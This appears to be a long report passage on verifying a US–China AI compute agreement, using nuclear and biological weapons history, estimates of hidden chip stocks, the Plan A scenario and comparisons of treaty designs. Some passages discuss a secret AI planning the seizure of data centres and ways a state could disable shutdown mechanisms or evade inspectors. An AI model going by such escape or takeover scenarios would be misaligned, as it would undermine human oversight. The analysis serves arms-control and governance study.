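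Americium builds up in plutonium after it is separated from spent fuel, so inspectors can use it to date the separation. A chip without a trustworthy log carries no physical trace of the models it has trained, though an inspector could compare serial numbers, suppliers' deliveries and electricity bills for inconsistencies.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A party that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Many governments thought germ weapons had little military value, and the United States had already given up its own, so cheating seemed unlikely to be worth the trouble.

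The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom could describe a believable civilian job to outsiders.

In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists argued for years about whether to believe it, since nobody had the right to inspect the site. Western governments understood the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

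That year Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended after a few years without opening Russia's military laboratories. The convention still has no standing inspection system. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, blames this partly on disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. He also cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that the technology made agreement harder because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

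The Soviet case counts against the expectation that a hidden AI project will leak because too many people know about it. Fourteen years passed between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection, and a hidden AI project might need to stay secret for only a year or two. But Soviet citizens could rarely travel or talk freely to foreigners, and they had no inspectorate to approach, so the case is better evidence about closed societies without inspections than about whistleblowers in general.

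### The test-ban talks and acceptable doubt

Governments can also disagree about how much cheating they are prepared to miss. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

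Neither number came from a technical calculation, according to Daley. If 70 tremors a year remained unexplained and one was a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have about a 4 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and 10 per cent with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but governments could not calculate what chance was good enough. Each side also had to weigh the risk of missing a test against the risk of letting spies in.

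The talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Opponents of a full ban had a real technical argument, because a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. How easily a state could do this in secret depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side tended to choose the assumptions that suited it.

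Daley expects similar arguments over compute. Engineers can estimate how likely a regime is to detect an undeclared training run of a given size, but politicians have to decide what size and probability they will accept. He describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and domestic critics use the doubt to demand even more access.

Better verification technology can still change what governments will agree to. An international network of about 300 monitoring stations has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, although the comprehensive test-ban treaty it serves has never come into force. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and trying out the methods before governments agreed on that treaty, probably far longer than an AI agreement could wait.

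### What the famous failures leave out

Iraq, North Korea and the Soviet Union are well known because they cheated, but most of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024 have never given inspectors much trouble (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). Baker cites a count of only seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while non-nuclear members of the NPT, and none of them got a weapon before leaving the treaty. He also found no known attempt to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the treaty's full safeguards.

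That record is encouraging about declared sites, but it could mean either that inspections deterred governments or that those that wanted a bomb worked elsewhere. The older safeguards failed to detect secret work in six of the seven states, all but North Korea. The stronger system under the Additional Protocol has no known major failure, but it has had only one serious test, in Iran, where inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states under both agreements for undeclared material or activities.

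Some cases went well because the government cooperated. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and already dismantled them. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, lists it with Iraq and Libya as one of three countries that inspectors helped to disarm. Baker notes that the case also taught the IAEA what it takes to confirm that nothing is left. A state that wants to prove its innocence can offer records and witnesses that inspectors could never obtain by force.

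Iraq is also the best warning against always assuming the worst. Inspectors returned in November 2002 after a four-year absence. By the following March, they had carried out 247 nuclear inspections at 147 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their search afterwards did not contradict the inspectors. Baute argues that the gap in inspections had left governments relying on ambiguous satellite images and stories from defectors. He is defending his own agency's work, but the later search supports him on the main point.

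Chip inspectors could easily make the same error by treating every gap between a declaration and the uncertain estimates of China's chip stock as proof of a hidden project. An honest government would then have no way to clear itself.

Some states may also have cheated without being caught. Baker doubts that many have done so with nuclear weapons, because a state that gets the bomb usually wants others to know, for deterrence or prestige. This reasoning applies less well to AI, because a government could use a secret model for research, espionage or planning, and might gain most if its rivals never found out.

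### How far chips resemble nuclear material

Baker wrote the most detailed comparison of nuclear and AI verification, mostly while he was a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team and before he led the 2025 study of AI verification. He is cautiously optimistic. He argues that each major difficulty in checking large-scale AI training, such as protecting secrets or paying for inspections, could be reduced to one that governments have already managed with nuclear weapons.

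Chip inspections would most resemble nuclear inspections in accounting for stocks. Counting chips is in some ways easier than tracking plutonium, which comes as powders and liquids that factories can never measure exactly. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, whereas uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread across many countries. Baker estimates that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA spent roughly $150 million on verification in 2022. His estimate would not hold for an agreement that required inspectors to check every group of more than 16 chips.

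Chips also lose value over time, unlike plutonium, most of which lasts for thousands of years. Relying on this would be risky. At the failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite for one fleet, a hidden stock of 32,000 chips would lose fewer than 150 in the first year. Hard use would probably raise that figure, but the stock could easily outlast a training run. Its performance would fall behind that of newer chips, but this matters only if the other parties are still buying them.

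Better algorithms help a cheating state by reducing the computing it needs to hide. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little in decades, so the IAEA has been able to keep the same significant quantities. Governments would have to keep lowering a similar threshold for hidden computing as training methods improved. Daley adds that developers can also improve a finished model without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

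The hardest difference to overcome may be that chips emit no radiation. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, which a swipe sample can reveal after the equipment has gone. An empty data centre might still have suspicious cabling and cooling, but those would not show what the chips had computed. Nuclear inspectors have never had to work out what a computer was doing, and Baker acknowledges that their experience is no obvious guide. His optimism therefore depends on a way to check how chips are used that is secure even against a state, and nobody has developed one yet.

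Nuclear history also provides the least evidence on the cases most relevant to a US–China agreement. The NPT lets both countries keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only selected facilities there under voluntary agreements, so neither has ever had to prove that it holds no undeclared material. The United States and the Soviet Union did let each other conduct intrusive inspections of their missile bases from the late 1980s. But missiles, unlike AI chips, have no everyday commercial use, and inspectors visited only declared sites, so each side had to rely on satellites and spies to find any others.

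Those treaties had a strong record, with one serious accusation of secret cheating across the three that had extensive inspections. The United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile, about five years after the work began. Baker tentatively considers that detection soon enough, because Russia needed about two more years to finish testing and had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. A hidden AI project could finish a large training run in 90 days and copy the model immediately, so detection after five years would come much too late.

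## What models and expert estimates say a hidden project could do

How soon inspectors must find a hidden project depends on how much it could do before they arrive. The computing power of a given number of chips can be calculated. Estimating how many chips a state could hide, and how far it would get with them, is much harder. Published estimates range from a detailed model to one researcher's admitted guess.

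### How many chips matter

On the assumptions used earlier (a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, of which a project uses 40 per cent), one H100 completes in a day:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

MIRI's draft agreement sets one of its thresholds at 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size would take about 29,000 days on one chip or 30 days on 960 chips. It would take about five years on 16 chips, the largest cluster that the draft exempts from registration. A project with 100,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days, about 600 times the threshold.

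These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers, about twice the speed assumed here. A project that trained at that precision would need about half as many chips, while one that struggled with immature software would need more.

Better training methods would reduce these numbers. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency used earlier for hidden sites:

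chips needed after n years = 960 ÷ 3ⁿ

The number falls to 320 after one year, about 107 after two and 12 after four, which is below the registration limit of 16. The threefold rate is only an illustration and reflects an industry in which thousands of people could experiment freely. An agreement that restricted research would presumably slow progress. If the yearly gain were only 1.5-fold, the number would take about ten years to fall below the limit.

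### Scher's guess about unmonitored chips

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft agreement, guesses that it would leave between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents unmonitored. He gives this range in an article for MIRI on whether countries would cheat, after warning that "nobody knows".

Scher expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips, and practically all new ones once they monitor the factories. The rest would include chips hidden before the agreement began. People could also pool other processors, such as gaming cards, and adapt them for AI, though he thinks inspectors would be quite likely to notice. He expects the number of undetected chips to shrink as chips break and inspectors keep searching, but he knows of no good estimate of how long chips last.

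The upper end of Scher's range is a little below Epoch AI's median of 660,000 for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Even at the lower end, a project with 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so hidden chips could break the draft's limit many times over. Scher thinks the number could probably be low enough not to be a major concern, but that depends on the project lacking something else, such as skilled researchers or enough time before other countries find it.

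A reader asked Scher what would stop a drug cartel from buying up chips that nobody could legally use any more. He replied that owners could keep running existing models on monitored chips, so the chips would still have a legal market, and that few people know how to develop frontier AI. This answer is fairly good for cartels but weaker for governments, which may already have such people working in their countries.

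### The hidden project in Plan A

The most detailed public model of a hidden project accompanies *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, which Semafor reports is headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China locate nearly all their AI chips, move them to data centres that the other side can audit, and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040.

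*Plan A* has the United States make only wise decisions but assumes that China will cheat if it can. Its supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese diversion effort that starts a year before the deal. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up with readers' comments, includes the main result, which is that the effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with 80 per cent confidence, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

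One reader quotes a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents from the supplement, which, according to a reply, does not account for the chance of detection. In the scenario itself, the hidden project has about 500,000, out of a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. That total is roughly ten times the 20.2 million in the earlier world estimate, so even a small percentage of it is a large number of chips.

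| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year at 40% of peak | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, low end | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Personal judgement |
| Scher, high end | 500,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | Personal judgement |
| Plan A scenario | 500,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | An assumption for one version of the future |
| Plan A median, before detection | 1.5 million | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | A model, with judgement in its inputs |

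The Plan A team thinks the hidden project would still make slow progress. It calculates that the project would need "somewhere north of a decade" before its AI could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, and give its owner a decisive advantage. This estimate is reported in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. Alexander puts the hidden share of AI computing capacity at 1.5 per cent. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's case for the plan, similarly says that about 99 per cent of this capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare.

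The estimate of a decade and Scher's figures describe different dangers. With 500,000 chips, a project could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and a half. Inspectors would have practically no time to react if they had to prevent any such run, but they might have years if their task were to prevent a rival from reaching superintelligence. Negotiators would have to decide which of these they want inspectors to prevent before they could say how many hidden chips are too many.

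### What the decade depends on

The hidden project in Plan A is slow mainly because it has far fewer chips than the legal projects. About half of the scenario's 200 million chips are used for AI research and development, so the legal projects together have around 200 times as much computing for this work as a hidden project with 500,000 chips.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Applying the same rule to the hidden project gives a rough idea of how sensitive its pace is to the assumptions:

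slowdown = 5^(log₁₀ of the ratio between legal and hidden computing)

At a ratio of 200, the hidden project would need about 40 years to make the progress that the legal projects would make in one year if they raced ahead together. With 1.5 million chips, it would need about 19 years. If ten times the computing made progress only three times as fast, the project with 500,000 chips would need 12 or 13 years. This calculation is much cruder than the paper's model, but it shows that a decade is a plausible result and that fairly modest changes to the inputs can halve or double it.

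The risk from hidden projects also depends on when the deal begins. According to a reply in the follow-up, things look good if it begins about a year before AI can fully automate programming, as in the scenario, and better if it begins earlier. If an intelligence explosion is already well under way, hidden projects become much more worrying, because they would start with AI systems that could do much of the research themselves.

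Leaks could also speed up the project, because it can copy other people's methods, though not their chips. Plan A therefore slows work on new algorithms and lets AI improve mostly through more computing. It also makes companies publish their algorithms, which gives the hidden project access to whatever they find. Plan A predicts that this rule will discourage companies from investing in such research. Romeo Dean, one of the six authors Tremlett (2026) lists in *AI 2040*, reportedly conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

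A single large improvement in algorithms could invalidate the estimate. One reader points out that a human brain may do the equivalent of only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about as much as one H100. Nobody knows the true figure, and no current AI learns as efficiently as a person. But if someone found a way to make AI learn that efficiently, 1.5 million hidden chips would be enough to run roughly a million artificial researchers.

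In its scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project both stays undetected and progresses fast enough to win at less than 10 per cent. The estimate depends on a chain of assumptions about compute, algorithms and detection, and there is no historical case to test it against. The AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about hidden projects while writing the scenario, remains substantially uncertain, and thinks further work could improve the analysis considerably.

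### Whether a hidden leader could take over the legal chips

Plan A makes hidden chips less important by letting the legal stock grow enormously. Davidson calls this legal stock dry tinder, objecting that it would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down.

By his reading of the supplement, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an explosion five times faster, it would be 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The country that broke the deal could also use all the published algorithms that the regulators had banned.

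A reader commenting on *AI 2040* suggests that a government that secretly built a smarter AI could use it to plan the seizure of a few per cent of the legal clusters. If the hidden project started with 1 per cent of the world's computing and the legal stock then grew 100-fold, seizing 3 per cent of that stock would give it 300 times its original computing. The reader would prefer to dismantle the chip supply chain, so that a hidden project that took the lead in AI would have no large clusters or robot factories to seize.

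A member of the AI Futures Project replied that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips gives little advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but might be decisive if the world had dismantled its advanced computing. By 2040, a decade of secret work could have made the hidden project's algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient. The member did not think the group's models clearly favoured either plan.

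Plan A's main defence against a takeover is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada, under the same conditions. If either country noticed the other breaking the deal, it could stop the messages and bomb the data centres.

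Davidson doubts that this would work in time. If an explosion takes two weeks, inspectors who need several days to confirm a violation may be too late. A cheating government might already have disabled the shutdown function or copied its best models elsewhere. He worries most that the other side would not go through with the destruction. In nuclear deterrence, each country holds back from attacking because it expects retaliation, but here the same expectation would discourage enforcement, since a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own.

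China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has 20 per cent of the world's computing capacity by 2040 and the United States has 35 per cent. If they destroyed each other's data centres, they would be left with the chips each had put in storage at the start. The United States has 80 per cent of those chips and China has 8 per cent, so China's computing capacity would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth.

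Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, which freezes the number of chips and lets algorithms improve slowly. He admits that this helps hidden projects more, because algorithms, unlike chips, leak. There seems to be no way to make both dangers small at once, since more legal computing makes it harder for a secret project to catch up but gives the project more to seize if it catches up.

### How much computing research needs

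As well as chips, a hidden project needs to find better methods, or at least keep up with those that others discover, and this can take surprisingly little hardware. Barnett studied the computing used to develop the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MIRI reports that developers made and tested about two-thirds of these innovations with less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also took less than 10²² FLOP each, which 16 H100s could perform in 18 days.

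*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the same study to make this point with a lower threshold. Around half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is more than an ordinary consumer owns, but far too few for any known method to find reliably. A limit on clusters above 16 H100s would directly affect only about a third of this kind of research.

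This probably overstates what a researcher with 16 chips could achieve. The study examines past ideas that worked, but a research group also has to try many that don't. Engineers at the large AI companies say that many methods look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Scher also cites evidence that the benefits of several of the most important innovations vary with scale, so small tests cannot show their full value.

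MIRI's draft agreement takes advantage of this. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²² FLOP on monitored chips would have to submit the code, and inspectors would check that it used only methods on an approved list. Secret researchers could not test a new idea at scale on those chips without revealing it. But the rule would not cover tests on hidden chips. With even 10,000 of them, the low end of Scher's range, a project could perform 10²² FLOP in about 40 minutes. The rule would hold back a group with a few dozen chips much more than a state that had prepared in advance.

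Even a small hidden cluster may also make declared chips more valuable to a government that wants to cheat, so the problems of hidden and declared chips are linked.

### Verifying limits on research

Since chip limits leave so much research possible, MIRI also wants governments to ban research that would advance frontier AI. Scher's 2026 catalogue describes 28 ways to check or support such a ban. He considers three kinds of violator: a competent state with secret data centres, an established AI company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups with few resources.

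| What the measures cover | Number | Examples | Weakness against a state-directed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | The state can silence witnesses and obstruct searches |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers | A secret organisation never declares itself |
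| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, monitoring of what AI models are asked to do | Hidden chips escape the checks |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Limits on building or sharing AI that can do research | Company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state |

Most of the measures work only if somebody has declared the organisation or the chips. Against hidden projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective. He suggests asylum for informants' families and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. This is compatible with Rahman's low rating of whistleblower programmes against states, since even a weak measure may be the best available.

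The inspectors' main advantage is that few people can do frontier AI research. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development and that only hundreds may be critical. He guesses that algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate if the 500 best researchers stopped. He also expects a ban to cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls both figures rough personal estimates.

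These estimates also describe what researchers and companies would do if left to choose. But a government running a secret programme could hire many of the researchers who had lost their jobs, exempt them from the ban and pay them well. If 500 experts left the public field and half of them went to work for the state, inspectors would have to notice 250 absences. Those absences would still be a more promising clue than an ordinary-looking building, because such researchers have colleagues abroad and publication records.

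This advantage will disappear if AI systems take over the research. Scher thinks they could be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement begins. A government can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its hardware allows, and the copies have no families to relocate or former colleagues who would notice their absence. A hidden project would then need only a capable model and enough chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification and says they would become more important if AI systems did the research.

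Even good verification would leave other governments unsure how far a hidden project had progressed, and the uncertainty would grow each year. Some people have suggested that the international authority run a closely supervised shadow project with only as many chips as it thinks a cheater might have. Scher has mixed feelings about this. It sometimes reminds him of a company paying someone to break into its own systems to test their security, but at other times he thinks it means that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", because the shadow project might create the dangerous AI that the agreement was meant to prevent.

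### Whether leaders would want to cheat

All these estimates describe what a government could do if it tried. Scher thinks that leaders who had signed an agreement because they feared human extinction would enforce it by accepting inspectors in their own laboratories, spending billions on better verification and threatening to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused monitoring. He calls this "verification at gunpoint". A reader of *AI 2040* doubts that either the United States or China would even attempt a hidden project, since both would be afraid of what it might build. He also thinks there is a better than 70 per cent chance that spies would uncover one, but he doesn't say how he arrived at that number.

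Another reader answers that fear changes where governments set the limit but not their reason to exceed it. A simple model makes the argument clearer. Let *e* be the ordinary benefit that a country gets from slightly more capable AI, *r* the extra risk it bears, and *g* the advantage it gains from being ahead of its rival. When both countries advance together, neither gets ahead, so they would sensibly stop where *e* equals *r*. A country that secretly goes a little further then gains:

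e + g − r = g

Greater fear raises *r*, so the two countries would agree on a lower limit, but at that limit each could still gain *g* by cheating.

This argument holds if risk rises gradually. If the next step beyond the limit carried a large chance of killing everyone, *r* would jump far above *e* + *g*, and no sane leader would take it. The leaders Scher describes believe they are in that position. The argument therefore depends less on how frightened leaders are than on whether they think they can safely go some distance past the limit. A government confident in its own engineers might well think it can.

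The model also leaves out punishment and honour. The first reader replies that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by cheating. His opponent agrees but says this is a separate reason to comply from fear. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government's public support for a treaty is weak evidence that it will comply. But the Soviet Union faced no inspections, and biological weapons did not threaten to escape everyone's control in the way that the leaders Scher describes would expect superintelligence to.

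The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project with less than a 10 per cent chance of success would not be worth attempting, but that depends on what the government stands to gain or lose. If failure always meant exposure, a government with a 10 per cent chance of success would need to value success at more than nine times the harm of being caught for the attempt to be worthwhile. But a project can also make too little progress and never be discovered, in which case the government loses only money and chips. The lower the chance of exposure, the more attractive a project that will probably fail becomes, especially to leaders who believe that superintelligence would permanently decide the balance of power.

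One reader of the group's blog thinks China would gain from the deal whatever happened to its hidden project, because the deal would slow the United States. This explains why China might sign, but not why it would then cheat, since it would get the same benefit by complying and wouldn't risk losing the deal. Another reader complains that Plan A treats China as a single actor. China's leaders might lose power under an agreement that made ordinary citizens much richer, and might want a secret AI for reasons that have little to do with the United States. The reply in the discussion is that losing the race to the United States would be more dangerous for those leaders than signing.

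## How treaty proposals turn an assumed adversary into safeguards

The most detailed designs for a compute agreement assume that a government might cheat, and they work out what inspectors would need to see. But the designs set limits of very different sizes and expect different amounts of help from the country under inspection.

### What the main designs assume

Baker and colleagues drew on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts to design six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, informants, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to verify a whole agreement on its own. A state could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them. The three that rely on people could start at short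 notice, but it is unclear how reliable they would be.

Scher and Thiergart start by locating the chips. They would then set aside data centres that are too small for a banned training run and check what the rest are doing. Each operator would keep a record of its chips' work, and inspectors would verify as much of it as they could:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours × (1 − share verified)

Verifying 95 per cent of a big data centre's work is not enough to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a run takes about 7 million H100-hours, and if the data centre has 100,000 H100s, the unverified 5 per cent comes to nearly 11 million H100-hours over 90 days.

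The scheme in Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is also designed for rival states. It relies on purpose-built verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified.

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the only one of the four designs written as a treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, because people could otherwise improve the many large models that companies have already released.

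| Design | Assumed adversary | Scale it covers | Main safeguards | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | A state determined to hide a violation | Thousands of AI chips used for several months | Six layers, from chip features to intelligence | Technical layers need more research, and smaller projects fall outside |
| Scher and Thiergart | A well-resourced state | Training runs above an agreed size | Chip tracking, inspections, checks on chip use | Most methods are years away, and training can be spread over many sites |
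| Harack and colleagues | Rival states | No fixed threshold | New verification hardware, a jointly verified data centre | Somebody has to develop the hardware first |
| Scher and colleagues | Secret state projects and countries outside the agreement | Clusters above 16 H100s, training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Registers, production monitoring, resident inspectors, challenge inspections | Small hidden sites and better algorithms |

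### How the threshold changes the adversary

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a limit on training: MIRI's draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The thresholds for their bans range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption that a chip reaches 40 per cent of its peak speed.

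| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Limits on cluster size, in H100s | H100s needed to break the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Monitoring above 16 | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | None given | 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above about 100, ban above about 10,000 | 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above about 1,000, ban above about 100,000 | 320,000 |

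Breaking a 10²⁷ limit in three months would take about 320 megawatts, which is very hard to hide in one place. Breaking a 10²⁴ limit in the same time would take about a third of a megawatt, and a building that uses so little power gives almost no outward sign of what it contains. An agreement with a low threshold therefore has to guard against many more potential violators, including quite small organisations.

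In the two proposals with the highest thresholds, the limits on cluster size matter more than the training ban. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, the largest that Miotti and colleagues would allow, would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A cheater would almost certainly exceed the size limit before breaking the training ban, which helps inspectors because chips are easier to count than operations.

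A high threshold is easier to police only for a while. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁷ would have to drop to 10²⁴ in a little over six years to keep covering the same models. Negotiators who choose a high number today would eventually need safeguards against small hidden sites as well.

The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no measures for finding hidden data centres, according to the same comparison. Miotti and colleagues would use satellites, aircraft and power records but do not provide for informants. Of the four proposals that set a threshold, only MIRI's draft provides for informants. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the eight proposals as a group focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding unknown ones.

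### Smugglers and private firms

A register of chips is the basic safeguard against smugglers and firms, and seven of the eight proposals include one. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, with the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of its chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need approval and have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a dealer could not write off good chips as scrap and sell them.

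Officials would compare the register with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. Governments could also buy up small clusters, or let the owners keep using their chips remotely after moving them to a declared data centre. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch traders. These measures are fairly promising as long as the government wants to find the chips.

An appendix to the draft sets shorter deadlines for big clusters than for small ones, roughly matching the time each size of cluster would need to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent of peak speed, so their times are about 40 per cent of what the earlier assumptions would give.

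| Cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The appendix's timetable is sensible, but it conflicts with the treaty text. The treaty would require a cluster of 20 chips to be registered within 120 days, but the timetable assumes that officials won't find clusters of about that size until the second year. Every country would probably be in breach after four months, and an honest government still searching for clusters would look much like one hiding them.

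The proposals do less to check customers. Only two of the eight require cloud companies to check who rents their chips, and only two include measures to detect illegal trade. Yet the known diversion cases depended heavily on front companies, and Chinese developers have rented large amounts of computing abroad. Without customer checks, a register would show where the chips are but not who is using them.

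### Governments that look the other way

A register is much less useful if the government that keeps it does not want to know what its companies are doing. Other countries then need information that this government does not control. Location checks can supply some of it if another party runs the landmark servers and chooses which chips must reply. Informants can supply more, because they may know about chips that never reply to these checks.

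Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the inspectors. An engineer who knows that a data centre has 20,000 chips would then notice if the company had declared 12,000. Inspectors would also meet staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for a company or government to stop people from talking.

The number of people involved makes a big difference. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as builders and maintenance staff. If people decide independently whether to speak up:

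chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance that one person reports)^(number of people)

If 287 people each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of them reports is 94 per cent. That falls to 25 per cent if the government picks more loyal staff and each person's chance drops to 0.1 per cent. With a team of 30 people at the original 1 per cent, it is 26 per cent. A government can therefore protect a secret by vetting people carefully or by employing fewer of them, and AI systems that do more of the research would help it employ fewer.

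MIRI's draft protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations, along with their families. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting and requires governments to offer them asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Punishing an informant would violate the treaty. The draft does not offer rewards, because governments might see them as payments for betraying one's country.

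The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would pay people who report breaches of export controls a share of the resulting fines. That makes sense for smuggling, because American officials can fine a company that does business in the United States. A government running its own hidden project is unlikely to pay a fine, so the parties to an agreement would have to fund the rewards themselves.

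When an informant exposes a company's violation, other governments still have to decide whether the company's government was involved. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments to report violations on their territory. The authorities there should usually find out before foreign inspectors do, so their silence would suggest that they were complicit. It would not prove complicity, because an incompetent regulator would be silent too.

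### Governments that direct the diversion

A government that is diverting chips can use its own police, records and officials against the inspectors. Scher and colleagues rate search methods separately for a government looking for chips on its own territory and for foreign inspectors checking that government's work. Several methods become much more or less useful when the government is the suspect.

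| Method | Government searching its own territory | Foreign inspectors checking that government |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence from people, and interviews | Very useful down to 100 H100s | Somewhat useful at every size |
| Buying up or storing chips | Very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 | Somewhat useful at every size |
| Police stings | Very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 | Not useful |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat useful at 10,000 and above | Very useful at 10,000 and above |
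| Informants | Somewhat useful down to 16 | Very useful down to 16 |

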